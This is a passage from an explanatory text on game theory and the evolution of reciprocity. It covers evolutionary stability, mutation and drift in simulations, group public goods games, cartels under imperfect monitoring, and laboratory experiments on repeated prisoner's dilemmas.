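In this model, defectors take over permanently only if tit for tat has fallen below 1/18 of the population before they arrive. If they arrive while tit for tat is still fairly common, they end up restoring it. A long period without defectors is more dangerous for cooperation, because drift then has time to remove tit for tat almost completely.

### Why no strategy is evolutionarily stable

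E(A, B) is the payoff strategy A earns against strategy B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either E(S, S) is larger than E(M, S), or the two are equal and E(S, M) is larger than E(M, M). The second condition covers newcomers that tie with the common strategy at first and would otherwise spread by drift.

Tit for tat fails this test against always cooperate, because each strategy earns 20 against itself and against the other. Always defect fails it against suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent. Among defectors, suspicious tit for tat always defects and earns the same 0. If drift makes it common, ordinary tit for tat can invade. A lone tit-for-tat player takes turns cooperating with each suspicious player and earns about 8.9, while the suspicious players earn 0 from one another. Cooperation can therefore start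 without a cluster.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe indirect invasions, in which a neutral newcomer opens the way for another strategy that could not have invaded alone. They report that in a long enough game, a path of indirect invasions leads out of every Nash equilibrium, cooperative or not. Neutral newcomers are easy to construct. When everyone uses the same deterministic strategy, many histories of play never occur, so a strategy that differs only after one of those histories earns exactly the same payoff.

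Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no pure strategy, one that doesn't involve chance, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game, because some mixture of newcomers can always invade it. A mixture of suspicious tit for tat and tit for two tats, for example, can invade tit for tat. Tit for two tats and tit for tat both earn 20 against players who cooperate. Against a suspicious player, tit for two tats earns 17 because it overlooks the opening defection, while tit for tat earns 8.9. Tit for two tats therefore does better as long as a few suspicious players keep appearing.

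Mistakes change this. If any move can go wrong, every history eventually occurs, so strategies that differ anywhere no longer earn exactly the same payoff. A strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, as contrite tit for tat is when mistakes are rare. But always defect also becomes stable, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses c and gains nothing. The advantage that keeps a strategy stable can also be very small. If 1% of moves are mistakes, a difference that matters only after both players make one in the same round comes up about once in 10,000 rounds. Drift easily overrides such a small advantage in a population of moderate size.

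Simulations show the cycles if they run for long enough. García and van Veelen report that in Axelrod's evolutionary simulations, with 20 players who remembered three rounds, cooperation collapsed and returned within 150 generations. In a later study by David Fogel, cooperation emerged in populations of 100, but most runs stopped after 200 generations, too early to tell whether cooperation would last. Kristian Lindgren simulated players who remembered up to five rounds, for up to 90,000 generations, and found cycles. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies do not remove the instability, and that the way players explore new strategies matters more for how much they cooperate.

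### The part played by chance

A lone tit-for-tat player soon disappears in a very large population of defectors, but in a smaller one a few others may copy it by luck. In the running example without mistakes, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once there are seven of them in a population of 100, or three in a population of 20.

In 2004, Nowak and colleagues worked out when this kind of luck is enough. A single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, so they counted selection as favouring a newcomer that takes over more often than that. By their one-third law, selection in a large population, when weak, favours a newcomer exactly when its strategy would earn more than the old one if newcomers made up a third of the population.

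The fraction is an average. When selection is weak, the number of newcomers rises and falls almost at random, and one more of them improves their chance of taking over by the same amount at any stage. Starting from a single newcomer, most invasions fail early, so changes in the newcomers' number happen at share x in proportion to 1 − x. Their payoff advantage changes in a straight line with x. It is therefore enough to know the advantage at the average share, which is

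∫x(1 − x)dx / ∫(1 − x)dx = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

At that share, a tit-for-tat player in the running example earns 6 per game and a defector earns 1, so the law's condition is easily met. That condition holds when δ is above 3c/(b + 2c), which is 0.6 here. Tit for tat is risk-dominant, meaning it earns more than defection in an evenly split population, when δ is above 2c/(b + c), or 0.5. Both thresholds are higher than 1/3, the value of δ at which tit for tat begins to deter defection. At δ = 0.4, for example, a population of tit-for-tat players could keep defectors out, but a single tit-for-tat player among defectors would take over less often than a neutral newcomer.

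Tit for tat's advantage can be modest even when the law holds. Baek and colleagues calculated that in a population of 100 where players slip in 1% of moves, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over from defectors, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied finite populations whose members could always cooperate, always defect or play tit for tat. Always defect was the only strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who alone switched strategy would get a lower payoff, so theories of infinite populations predicted defection. The finite populations instead cycled from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and they could spend nearly all their time at tit for tat.

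When mutations are rare enough, each mutant either takes over the population or vanishes before the next one appears. The time the population spends with each strategy then depends on how hard that strategy is to displace. Defectors quickly replace unconditional cooperators. If players make no mistakes, a single unconditional cooperator replaces tit for tat with a probability of only 1/N, where N is the population size. If a single tit-for-tat player replaces defectors with a higher probability than that, the population spends more time with tit for tat than with defection.

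Mistakes can reverse this result. In the model of Baek and colleagues, mistakes give unconditional cooperators a clear advantage over tit for tat, so they displace it much more easily. Always defect was the most common strategy at the parameter values the researchers used to illustrate the cycle.

Large populations can also get stuck in defection. At a given intensity of selection, tit for tat almost never spreads by chance from one player to 5.6% of a very large population, while a neutral mutant's chance of taking over a population of size N falls only as 1/N. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large population spends almost all its time defecting if mutations are rare enough and the only available strategies are always defect, generous tit for tat and always cooperate.

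### What becomes of extortioners

Very small populations favour rival strategies. In a population of two, a strategy can spread only if its user outscores the other member, which tit for tat never does. In larger populations, a strategy's users need high total payoffs for it to spread. Extortioners, the rivals that take a fixed multiple of an opponent's gains, earn too little from one another.

In an endless game with b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 averages 2.4 per round against an unconditional cooperator, who averages 0.8. Extortioners earn 0 from one another, so an unconditional cooperator in a population full of them does better than they do, and cooperation starts to spread. Tit-for-tat players earn 2 from one another, while an extortioner among them averages 0 and dies out.

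Extortioners can still help cooperation to begin. Among defectors they earn 0, as the defectors do, so they can become common by drift. Unlike defectors, they cooperate often enough with a cooperative opponent to make its cooperation worthwhile. García and van Veelen, summarising earlier simulations, likewise describe extortion as a catalyst for cooperation but never a stable outcome.

### How much cooperation evolves

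Many simulations of direct reciprocity have assumed small populations and very rare mutations. Assuming rare mutations saves a lot of computing, because an exact formula then gives each new strategy's chance of taking over. In these simulations, strategies with one round of memory reached high levels of cooperation only if the benefit b was more than about twice the cost c. Strategies that use only the opponent's last move needed an even larger benefit. By these results, much everyday help, where the benefit is perhaps one and a half times the cost, would not evolve through reciprocity.

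Tkadlec and colleagues questioned the assumption that mutations are rare, citing experiments in which people try out new strategies far more often than the formula allows. When they made mutations frequent in populations of 100 and 200, cooperation reached high levels even with b only slightly above c. In populations of 100, the best mutation rates were 1% to 3% for strategies that consider only the opponent's last move, and 3% to 5% for those that consider both players' last moves.

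The effect also appears in a smaller model with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten. The cost of cooperating was 0.7 of the benefit, and the population had 100 members. When everyone picked strategies at random, 57% of moves were cooperative. With mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, about 90% were cooperative. At rates of 0.4% or less, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

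Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding conditional cooperators to a population of defectors, so they become numerous enough to earn more than defectors much sooner than if each had to succeed alone. It also keeps adding a few defectors to a cooperative population, which gives generous tit for tat an advantage over always cooperate. In the running example, generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 loses 4 to a defector, while always cooperate loses 10. If 1% of the population defects, always cooperate therefore earns 0.06 less per game than generous tit for tat. That difference is enough to slow the drift towards leniency if the population is large enough for selection to outweigh chance.

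A further simulation supports this account. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced the strategy "always cooperate" with a second copy of "always defect", cooperation was high whenever the mutation rate was low enough. Rare mutation harmed cooperation only when the population could drift into unconditional cooperation.

### The 2026 simulations

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended the idea to larger populations. His standard design had 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%. In each generation, every player chose one random partner for an endless game, then either mutated or compared payoffs with a role model. Strategies with two rounds of memory needed 16 probabilities of cooperating, compared with four for one round. A mutation redrew each probability. One third of the draws gave almost 0, one third almost 1, and the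 rest any value in between.

The populations started with random strategies and reached the highest possible average payoff in every kind of prisoner's dilemma Nowak tried, with either length of memory. In the donation game, this means nearly full cooperation. When the cost was about 95% of the benefit and players remembered two rounds, the median level of cooperation was 54% in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000.

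Nowak also measured how long cooperation and defection lasted at that cost, with one round of memory. In populations of 100, more mutation always shortened the spells of cooperation. In populations of 1,000, a mutation rate of about 0.03% lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, two and a half times as long as when mutations were extremely rare. He attributes the difference to the variety of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. But mutation increased cooperation mainly by shortening the spells of defection. With rare mutation, a population of 1,000 stayed in defection for about 80,000 generations at a time, but at a mutation rate of 0.5% it escaped within a few hundred.

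These results don't contradict the older ones, since Nowak's populations of 100 also did badly when cooperation was expensive. The disagreement is over which conditions resemble those of real populations, and several of his choices matter to the answer:

- **Cost.** With a cost of 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed in populations of fewer than about 2,500. At 99.8% it collapsed even in populations of 10,000.
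- **Intensity of selection.** If payoffs hardly affected copying, cooperation did not evolve. If players almost always copied whoever earned more, small populations stayed in defection and larger ones cooperated only within a narrow range of mutation rates.
- **Mistakes.** Nowak's standard strategies went against their usual move as rarely as once in 10,000 rounds. When he raised that minimum to about 1%, some games no longer reached the highest payoff.
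- **Length.** The games were endless or had a 0.1% chance of ending after each round. In games of ten rounds on average, tit for tat cannot deter defection at all if the cost is more than 90% of the benefit.

The kind of mutation also affects how much cooperation evolves. When Nowak drew probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, many of the games he studied fell short of the highest payoff. When he allowed only values close to 0 or 1, strategies with two rounds of memory still succeeded, but strategies with one round failed in most games. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had already objected that some strategies are easier to reach than others from a given starting point. The more realistic mutation patterns they tried led to less cooperation.

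More mutation does not increase cooperation in every setting. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reports simulations with populations of 100 in which cooperation averaged 82.5% without mutation and 79.4% at a mutation rate of 5%. The difference is within the margin of error, and cooperation was already so common without mutation that it had little room to increase.

Learning may also work differently from imitation. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who had no wider population in which to find more successful players to copy. Instead, the players repeatedly tried small changes to their own strategies and adopted those that raised their own payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection.

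All the population models above also assume that a single mutation can turn a defector into a working reciprocator. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* tests this assumption with simulated robots whose behaviour had to evolve. Reciprocity never arose spontaneously, and nearly all the robots in the evolved populations were plain defectors. When the researchers added about one ready-made reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations and the robots helped each other a good deal.

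## Groups of more than two and actions that are hard to see

In most of the models so far, players meet in pairs and learn each other's moves before the next round. Many social dilemmas involve more players, whose actions are harder to observe. A government deciding whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions faces every other government at once, and may wait years for reliable figures on what the others did.

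### Tit for tat in a group

The usual model is the public goods game. Each of n players either keeps 1 or pays it into a common pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. If everyone pays, each gets back 2, a gain of 1. But with four players, a contribution returns only 2/4 = 0.5 to the person who made it, so a player gains 0.5 by keeping the money, whatever the others do. With ten players, the gain from keeping it is 0.8.

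In a group, tit for tat becomes a threshold rule. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least M of the other players cooperated in the previous round. The strictest version requires all n − 1 others to have cooperated. If one player defects, the others all defect in the next round. From then on everybody sees defectors, so cooperation never resumes, even if the first defector goes back to contributing. With three or more players, the strictest rule therefore works like grim trigger, and only permanent defection needs checking. A defector earns 2(n − 1)/n in one round and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is at least as good when

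1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2(n − 1)/n, or δ ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)).

This value is 1/3 with four players and 4/9 with ten, and it stays below 1/2 however large the group. Once everyone follows the rule, group size has little effect on whether reciprocators can deter a defector.

A laxer rule allows free riding. If four players each require only two of the others to have cooperated, a lone defector earns 1.5 per round and nobody reacts, because each of the other three still sees two cooperators, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium at any δ. But three reciprocators can keep cooperating despite one permanent defector. Each of them earns 0.5 per round, and one who stopped contributing would earn 1 in that round and nothing afterwards, so all three do best to continue if δ is at least 1/2.

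### Why large groups rarely get started

In a population of defectors, a player using the strictest rule benefits only if every other member of the group is a reciprocator too. Let z be the share of reciprocators in a large population that forms groups at random. All n − 1 others are reciprocators with probability zⁿ⁻¹. In any other group, a reciprocator contributes once for nothing and ends up 1 − 2/n behind where defecting would have left it. Reciprocators earn more than defectors if

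zⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − 2/n)(1 − δ)/δ.

| Players in the group | Lowest δ that deters defection | Share of reciprocators needed at δ = 0.9 | Share needed at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 76% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 89% | 78% |

In the two-player running example, the shares were 5.6% and 0.5%. Longer games helped a great deal there, but they help much less with groups of ten, because reciprocators are seldom in a group that can benefit from the extra rounds.

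Clusters do not solve the problem as easily for larger groups as they did for pairs. Suppose each of the other members of a reciprocator's group is also a reciprocator with probability p, independently of the rest. At δ = 0.9, reciprocators in a group of four need a p of about 25%, while players who always cooperate need 33%. In a group of ten, reciprocators need 44.1% and players who always cooperate need 44.4%. At that size, reciprocity adds almost nothing to the advantage that cooperators get from meeting each other, as relatives do. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar conclusion in 1988. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

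That conclusion depends on how reciprocators are spread across groups. If each ten-player group that had any reciprocators contained either one or ten, a reciprocator would need only a 7.4% chance of being in a group of ten reciprocators. The same average clustering can therefore be more than enough or far too little, depending on the distribution. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, derived how much relatedness threshold strategies need in order to spread when rare, if groups stay together for a very long time. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) modelled the two-level population structure of hunter-gatherer societies and found that earlier work had been too pessimistic. Even so, cooperation evolved only if groups were small and relatedness within ethnolinguistic groups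 was at the high end of the measured range.

Lowering the threshold helps reciprocity start spreading but can keep it from taking over the population. In groups of four at δ = 0.9, reciprocators who require two other cooperators begin to spread when they make up 23% of the population instead of 38%. They stop spreading at about 69%, because defectors are then often in groups where reciprocators keep cooperating despite them. One threshold may balance these effects best. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies, which found that each group size has a threshold at which reciprocity does most to help cooperation emerge.

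### Punishing the group for one member's defection

Withholding help in a two-player game hurts only the player who defected, but in a public goods game it hurts every other member of the group. When one member of a four-player group stops contributing in response to a defection, each of the other three loses 0.5, even though two of them did nothing wrong. In a group of ten, eight of the nine players who lose are innocent. These innocent players may also mistake the retaliation for free riding and stop contributing themselves.

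This makes mistakes more damaging as well as more frequent. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, someone in a group of ten makes a mistake in almost one round in ten, and under the strictest rule the first mistake ends cooperation permanently.

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) examines another way of punishing the wrong person. Players meet in pairs drawn from a population, and generalized reciprocators treat their next partner as their last one treated them. They can sustain cooperation under the same condition as direct reciprocators, δ > c/b, where δ is the chance that the same two players meet again, but they must forgive much less often. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, direct reciprocators can forgive up to the earlier limit of 63% of defections in a population of any size. For generalized reciprocators the limit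 is 17% in a population of ten and 4% in a population of 50, because most of the retaliation falls on someone other than the defector. In simulations with δ = 0.99, populations restricted to direct reciprocity mostly cooperated, while those restricted to generalized reciprocity defected.

### Penalties aimed at the defector

One remedy is to keep contributing and penalise the defector separately, for example with a fine or by refusing private favours. In the four-player game, defecting leaves a player worse off, even in a single round, once the penalties total more than 0.5, or about 0.17 from each of the three others. In a group of ten, the total must exceed 0.8, or about 0.09 from each of the nine others. The penalty each punisher must impose shrinks as the group grows, which is the opposite of what happens when players withdraw their contributions.

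If imposing a fine lowers the punisher's own payoff, however, each player would prefer to leave the job to the others, so punishment creates a second public goods problem. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that people punish non-cooperators even when they will not meet them again, and treat this as an evolutionary puzzle. The problem partly eases once cooperation is common, because punishers rarely have to act when there are few defectors. It is worst at the beginning, when a lone punisher faces many defectors and cannot impose a large enough penalty.

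Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, considered punishers who act only if enough others will join them. This spares a lone punisher most of the cost, but not all of it, because each punisher must first punish or send a costly signal to find out how many others are willing. In a group with too few punishers, that initial cost brings no benefit. Any targeted penalty also requires the group to know who defected.

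### All-or-none rules

A group can instead keep collective punishment short. Pinheiro and colleagues considered every rule that bases a player's next move on how many group members, including the player, cooperated in the last round. They let these rules compete in a population of 100, with groups of two to ten, an average of 25 rounds per game, and errors in 5% of moves. The most successful rules were all-or-none, which cooperates only after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected, and close variants of it. With two players, all-or-none is the same as win-stay, lose-shift.

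Larger groups also recover from a slip after one round in which everyone defects. When 1% of moves are slips, ten players who follow the rule try to cooperate in about 90% of rounds, but this falls to 60% when 5% of moves are slips. Like win-stay, lose-shift, the rule also keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading.

The short punishment is a weaker deterrent. In the doubled-contribution game, a defector gains 1 − 2/n immediately and loses 1 in the next round, which takes place with probability δ. The rule therefore deters defection only if

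δ ≥ 1 − 2/n,

which is 0.5 with four players, 0.8 with ten and 0.9 with 20. The success that Pinheiro and colleagues found across group sizes depends partly on how they set the payoffs. In their comparison of groups of different sizes, each contribution returned 85% of its value to the contributor, so the organiser in effect multiplied the pot by 8.5 in a group of ten. Defecting gained a player only 0.15, while a round of lost cooperation cost 7.5. Many real public goods do not become so much more productive as more people join.

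Like other group rules, all-or-none has difficulty getting established among permanent defectors. Pinheiro and colleagues found that it spreads only when its share of the population exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the multiplier on contributions is higher. A single permanent defector can also exploit the rest of the group every second round, just as it can exploit a win-stay, lose-shift player.

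### When defections come to light late

Retaliation has to wait until someone notices the defection. Suppose that two players use grim trigger, but each learns of a defection only after L rounds, where L = 1 means before the next round. A permanent defector then earns T for L rounds instead of one, and P from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸP/(1 − δ),

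which rearranges to

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When L = 1, this is the earlier condition. In the donation game the right-hand side is c/b, and the same limit applies to a version of tit for tat that copies its opponent's move from L rounds ago. Each cooperative move costs c at once but brings b only after L rounds, when it is worth δᴸb. The table gives the minimum δ for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Rounds before a defection comes to light | Minimum δ | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
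|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18.7 |

With these payoffs, players facing a long delay can sustain cooperation only if they expect their relationship to last about as long as a defection can stay hidden. A larger benefit helps, but only up to a point. At δ = 0.9, b must be at least 1.1 times c if players learn of defections before the next round, 1.7 times c if they learn after five rounds, and 2.9 times c after ten.

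An unnoticed defection has the same effect as a forgiven one, so the limit on forgiveness in generous tit for tat applies to the combined share of defections that players miss or forgive. In the running example at δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat players must notice at least 37% of defections, and those who miss many can forgive only a small share of the ones they notice.

### When players see only a noisy result

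Often players cannot see each other's moves and have to judge them by a result that also depends on luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Restricting output is cooperation among the firms, though their customers pay more because of it. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a rival has overproduced or merely that demand was weak.

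In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, all of them produce at competitive levels for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The firms cooperate if that added risk costs each of them at least as much as it would gain by overproducing.

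A small version of the model uses the running example, with the payoffs now as averages over good and bad luck. Bill and Rose cannot see each other's moves, but after every round both learn whether their joint result was good or bad. It is bad 10% of the time if both cooperate and 50% of the time if one defects. After a bad result, both defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation. Let V be each player's expected total from the start of a cooperative spell. At δ = 0.9,

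V = 2 + δ(0.9V + 0.1δ²V), so V is about 17.1.

A bad result lowers each player's expected payoff by δ(1 − δ²)V, or about 2.9. Defecting once raises the chance of a bad result by 0.4, so the defector expects to lose about 1.2, more than the 1 gained by defecting. One round of punishment would not be enough, since the expected loss would be only about 0.7. Permanent punishment would deter defection but reduce V to 10.5, because a bad result would eventually occur by chance and end cooperation.

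Both players know that nobody defects during the cooperative spells of this equilibrium, so they know that a bad result was bad luck. They must still punish each other, because otherwise a defection would carry no risk and each would have a reason to defect. The punishment is credible because a player whose partner is defecting for two rounds does best by defecting as well. Because of these punishments, the players earn 17.1 instead of the 20 they would earn with perfect information.

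In Green and Porter's model, occasional price wars keep a cartel together. They concluded that economists had been wrong to interpret a sudden fall in prices, followed later by a sharp rise, as a cartel collapsing and re-forming. In their example, an industry has a 2.5% chance each week of a price low enough to start a ten-week price war, so one starts about once a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, and Green and Porter regarded the match as presumptive evidence that the railways had behaved in this way.

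The model also gives firms no way to punish one firm alone, even if they suspect it of cheating, because they all sell the same product in one market and a price war affects them all. They can only choose how low the price must fall before they react, and how strongly to react. The economist David Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that mild punishment after a wide range of bad results is generally less efficient than severe punishment after a narrower range, because the wider range is worse at separating cheating from bad luck.

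### When each player sees something different

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they all know when a price war starts and when it ends. Without a shared signal, players cannot coordinate in this way. Suppose Bill and Rose each receive a private report on the other's conduct, and each report wrongly shows a defection 10% of the time, independently of the other report. While both cooperate, exactly one of them receives a false report in 18% of rounds, and both do in only 1%. So when Rose sees a defection, Bill has usually seen nothing wrong. If she punishes him, he is likely to see an unprovoked defection.

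Rose also has less incentive to punish when reports are private. With a public signal, she punishes because she knows that Bill is about to defect too, but a private report gives her no such assurance. If she is confident that he is following a cooperative strategy, the best explanation for a bad report is that it is wrong. Punishing him would then risk a feud for no reason, so she may prefer to ignore the report. But if he expects her to ignore bad reports, he can defect safely.

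Players in larger groups are more likely to disagree about what happened. If ten players each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one of them sees a defection in 65% of rounds in which everybody cooperated. A group that punished after a single report would therefore be punishing most of the time. Waiting for several reports requires a way to collect them and a reason for players to report honestly.

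Groups can try to turn private information into shared information. The firms in one price-fixing cartel, for example, hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied cartels in which each firm's prices are secret but its sales are public. Sales are an imperfect guide to cheating, since a firm may sell more because it secretly cut its price or because customers happened to prefer it that month. But unlike a single market price, sales figures can help members identify the likely defector and penalize it, instead of starting a price war that hurts them all.

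## Evidence from people and animals

The folk theorem allows almost any outcome in a long game, and the predictions of population models depend on their assumptions. Laboratory experiments can narrow the possibilities, because researchers can set the payoffs and the continuation probability and record what people do. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, since nobody knows the exact payoffs for soldiers, governments or bats.

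### When people cooperate

To create a game with no known end, researchers have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues, with a probability δ that the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. In their experiment, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. But participants played one game at each δ, against a programmed opponent, and had little chance to learn.

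In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play 23 to 77 repeated games each, with a new partner drawn at random for every game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 points, at 0.6 cents a point. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game.

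| δ | R | Minimum δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium | Share of conditional cooperators needed | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | none is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

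The third column is (T − R)/(T − P), the threshold for δ derived earlier for grim trigger. The fourth shows the share of possible partners who must play grim trigger or tit for tat, rather than always defect, for doing the same to be worthwhile. When δ = 1/2 and R = 40, cooperating with a conditional cooperator earns 80 in total and defecting earns 75, so cooperating gains 5. Against a defector, cooperating in the first round earns 37 in total and always defecting earns 50, so cooperating loses 13. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if at least 13 in 18 partners, or 72%, are conditional cooperators.

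Cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% at the start of a session to about 6% after 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, meaning the share needed was above one half, it fell from 31% to 22%. It rose only where it was also risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%, and even there three of the nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they began with. A cooperative equilibrium therefore seems to be necessary for lasting cooperation among experienced players, but it is not sufficient.

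A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with experienced players. In the first game, the same increase in δ would raise cooperation from 49% to 62%, again a modest effect. By the fifteenth game, it would raise cooperation from 20% to 81%. One or both of them had worked on 40% of the papers, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

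The survey also shows that people care about S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, although it does not appear in the equilibrium condition's threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). In two experiments with δ = 0.875, the temptation to defect was similar and cooperation was risk-dominant, but cooperation in the seventh game was 86% in one and only about a third in the other. The main difference was the loss from cooperating with a defector, which was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation in the first experiment and three and a half times that gain in the second. A player who is unsure what the other will do has good reason to consider S, and the share of cooperators needed takes it into account.

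That share also helps explain why groups with identical payoffs can end up with different levels of cooperation. People whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to do so themselves in their next game, with a new partner. People whose last game had lasted 15 rounds were 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those whose last game had lasted five. Chance in a few early games can therefore push a group above or below the threshold.

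Players also respond to whether the end is known. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in games with a random end than in fixed games of the same average length. But backward induction describes behavior poorly in fixed games of more than a few rounds. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, report that players learn to defect early in games of two or four rounds, while in longer games they cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and on the last day cooperation still lasted until round eight. This roughly matches the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which each player thinks the other may be a conditional cooperator.

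The evidence that character explains the remaining differences is weak. The survey found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender, economics training or personality, at least where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Generosity does not seem to matter much either. People who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task cooperated more only in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In another experiment, players could make their move depend on whether the current round was the last. They defected more often if it was, and most of them seem to have cooperated so that their partners would cooperate in return.

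### Which strategies people use

Experimenters see how a player responded to one history of play, but not how the player would have responded to others. If two people cooperate for six rounds, each could be playing tit for tat, grim trigger or always cooperate, because these strategies differ only after a defection.

The usual method starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. Suppose mistakes occur in 10% of moves, and a player plays C, C, D, C against a partner who plays C, D, C, C.

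| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Chance of producing the player's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner** | C | D | C | C | |
| **The player** | C | C | D | C | |
| **Tit for tat would play** | C | C | D | C | 66% |
| **Grim trigger would play** | C | C | D | D | 7% |
| **Always cooperate would play** | C | C | C | C | 7% |
| **Always defect would play** | D | D | D | D | 0.1% |

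This player's moves are nine times as likely under tit for tat as under the next-best strategies. The method compares strategies in this way across all players and games at once to find the mixture of strategies and the rate of mistakes that make the recorded choices most likely.

Applied to the New York experiment with six candidate strategies, the method attributed 92% of play to always defect in the condition least favourable to cooperation. In the most favourable condition, it attributed none to always defect and 56% to tit for tat. Across all conditions, those two strategies alone could explain 80% of the choices made late in the sessions. The survey found a similar pattern elsewhere. Always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger together accounted for most of play in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, and for at least 70% in 11.

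The finer distinctions are much less certain. With δ = 3/4 and R = 40, Dal Bó and Fréchette originally estimated that 33% of players used tit for tat, 30% always cooperated and 27% used grim trigger. A reanalysis with 11 candidate strategies instead of six lowered these estimates to 21%, 0% and 4%, and assigned more than half of the players to strategies that were not on the original list or that the survey does not name. Only the estimate for always defect stayed the same, at 11%. If a popular strategy is missing from the list, the method assigns its users to the candidate that resembles it most.

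Researchers can also ask people to write down a full strategy and let a computer play it for them. This avoids having to infer strategies from choices, but people may not think in strategies until someone asks for one. In one such experiment, 35% of participants chose grim trigger and 30% chose tit for tat when δ = 3/4 and R = 48. The estimates from ordinary choices under the same conditions were 2% and 55%. Both methods indicate that most people cooperate conditionally, but their results differ on how people punish. Researchers also dispute whether people follow definite rules at all. Yves Breitmoser has argued that most experienced players choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the last round. Against this, the survey reports that, after the first four games, five definite strategies fit every choice in 79% of play in games lasting more than two rounds.

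### When moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied 384 people playing donation games in which the computer sometimes reversed a move. In the main conditions, it reversed one move in eight on average. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so any defection by their partner might have been an accident. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and the benefit b was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost c.

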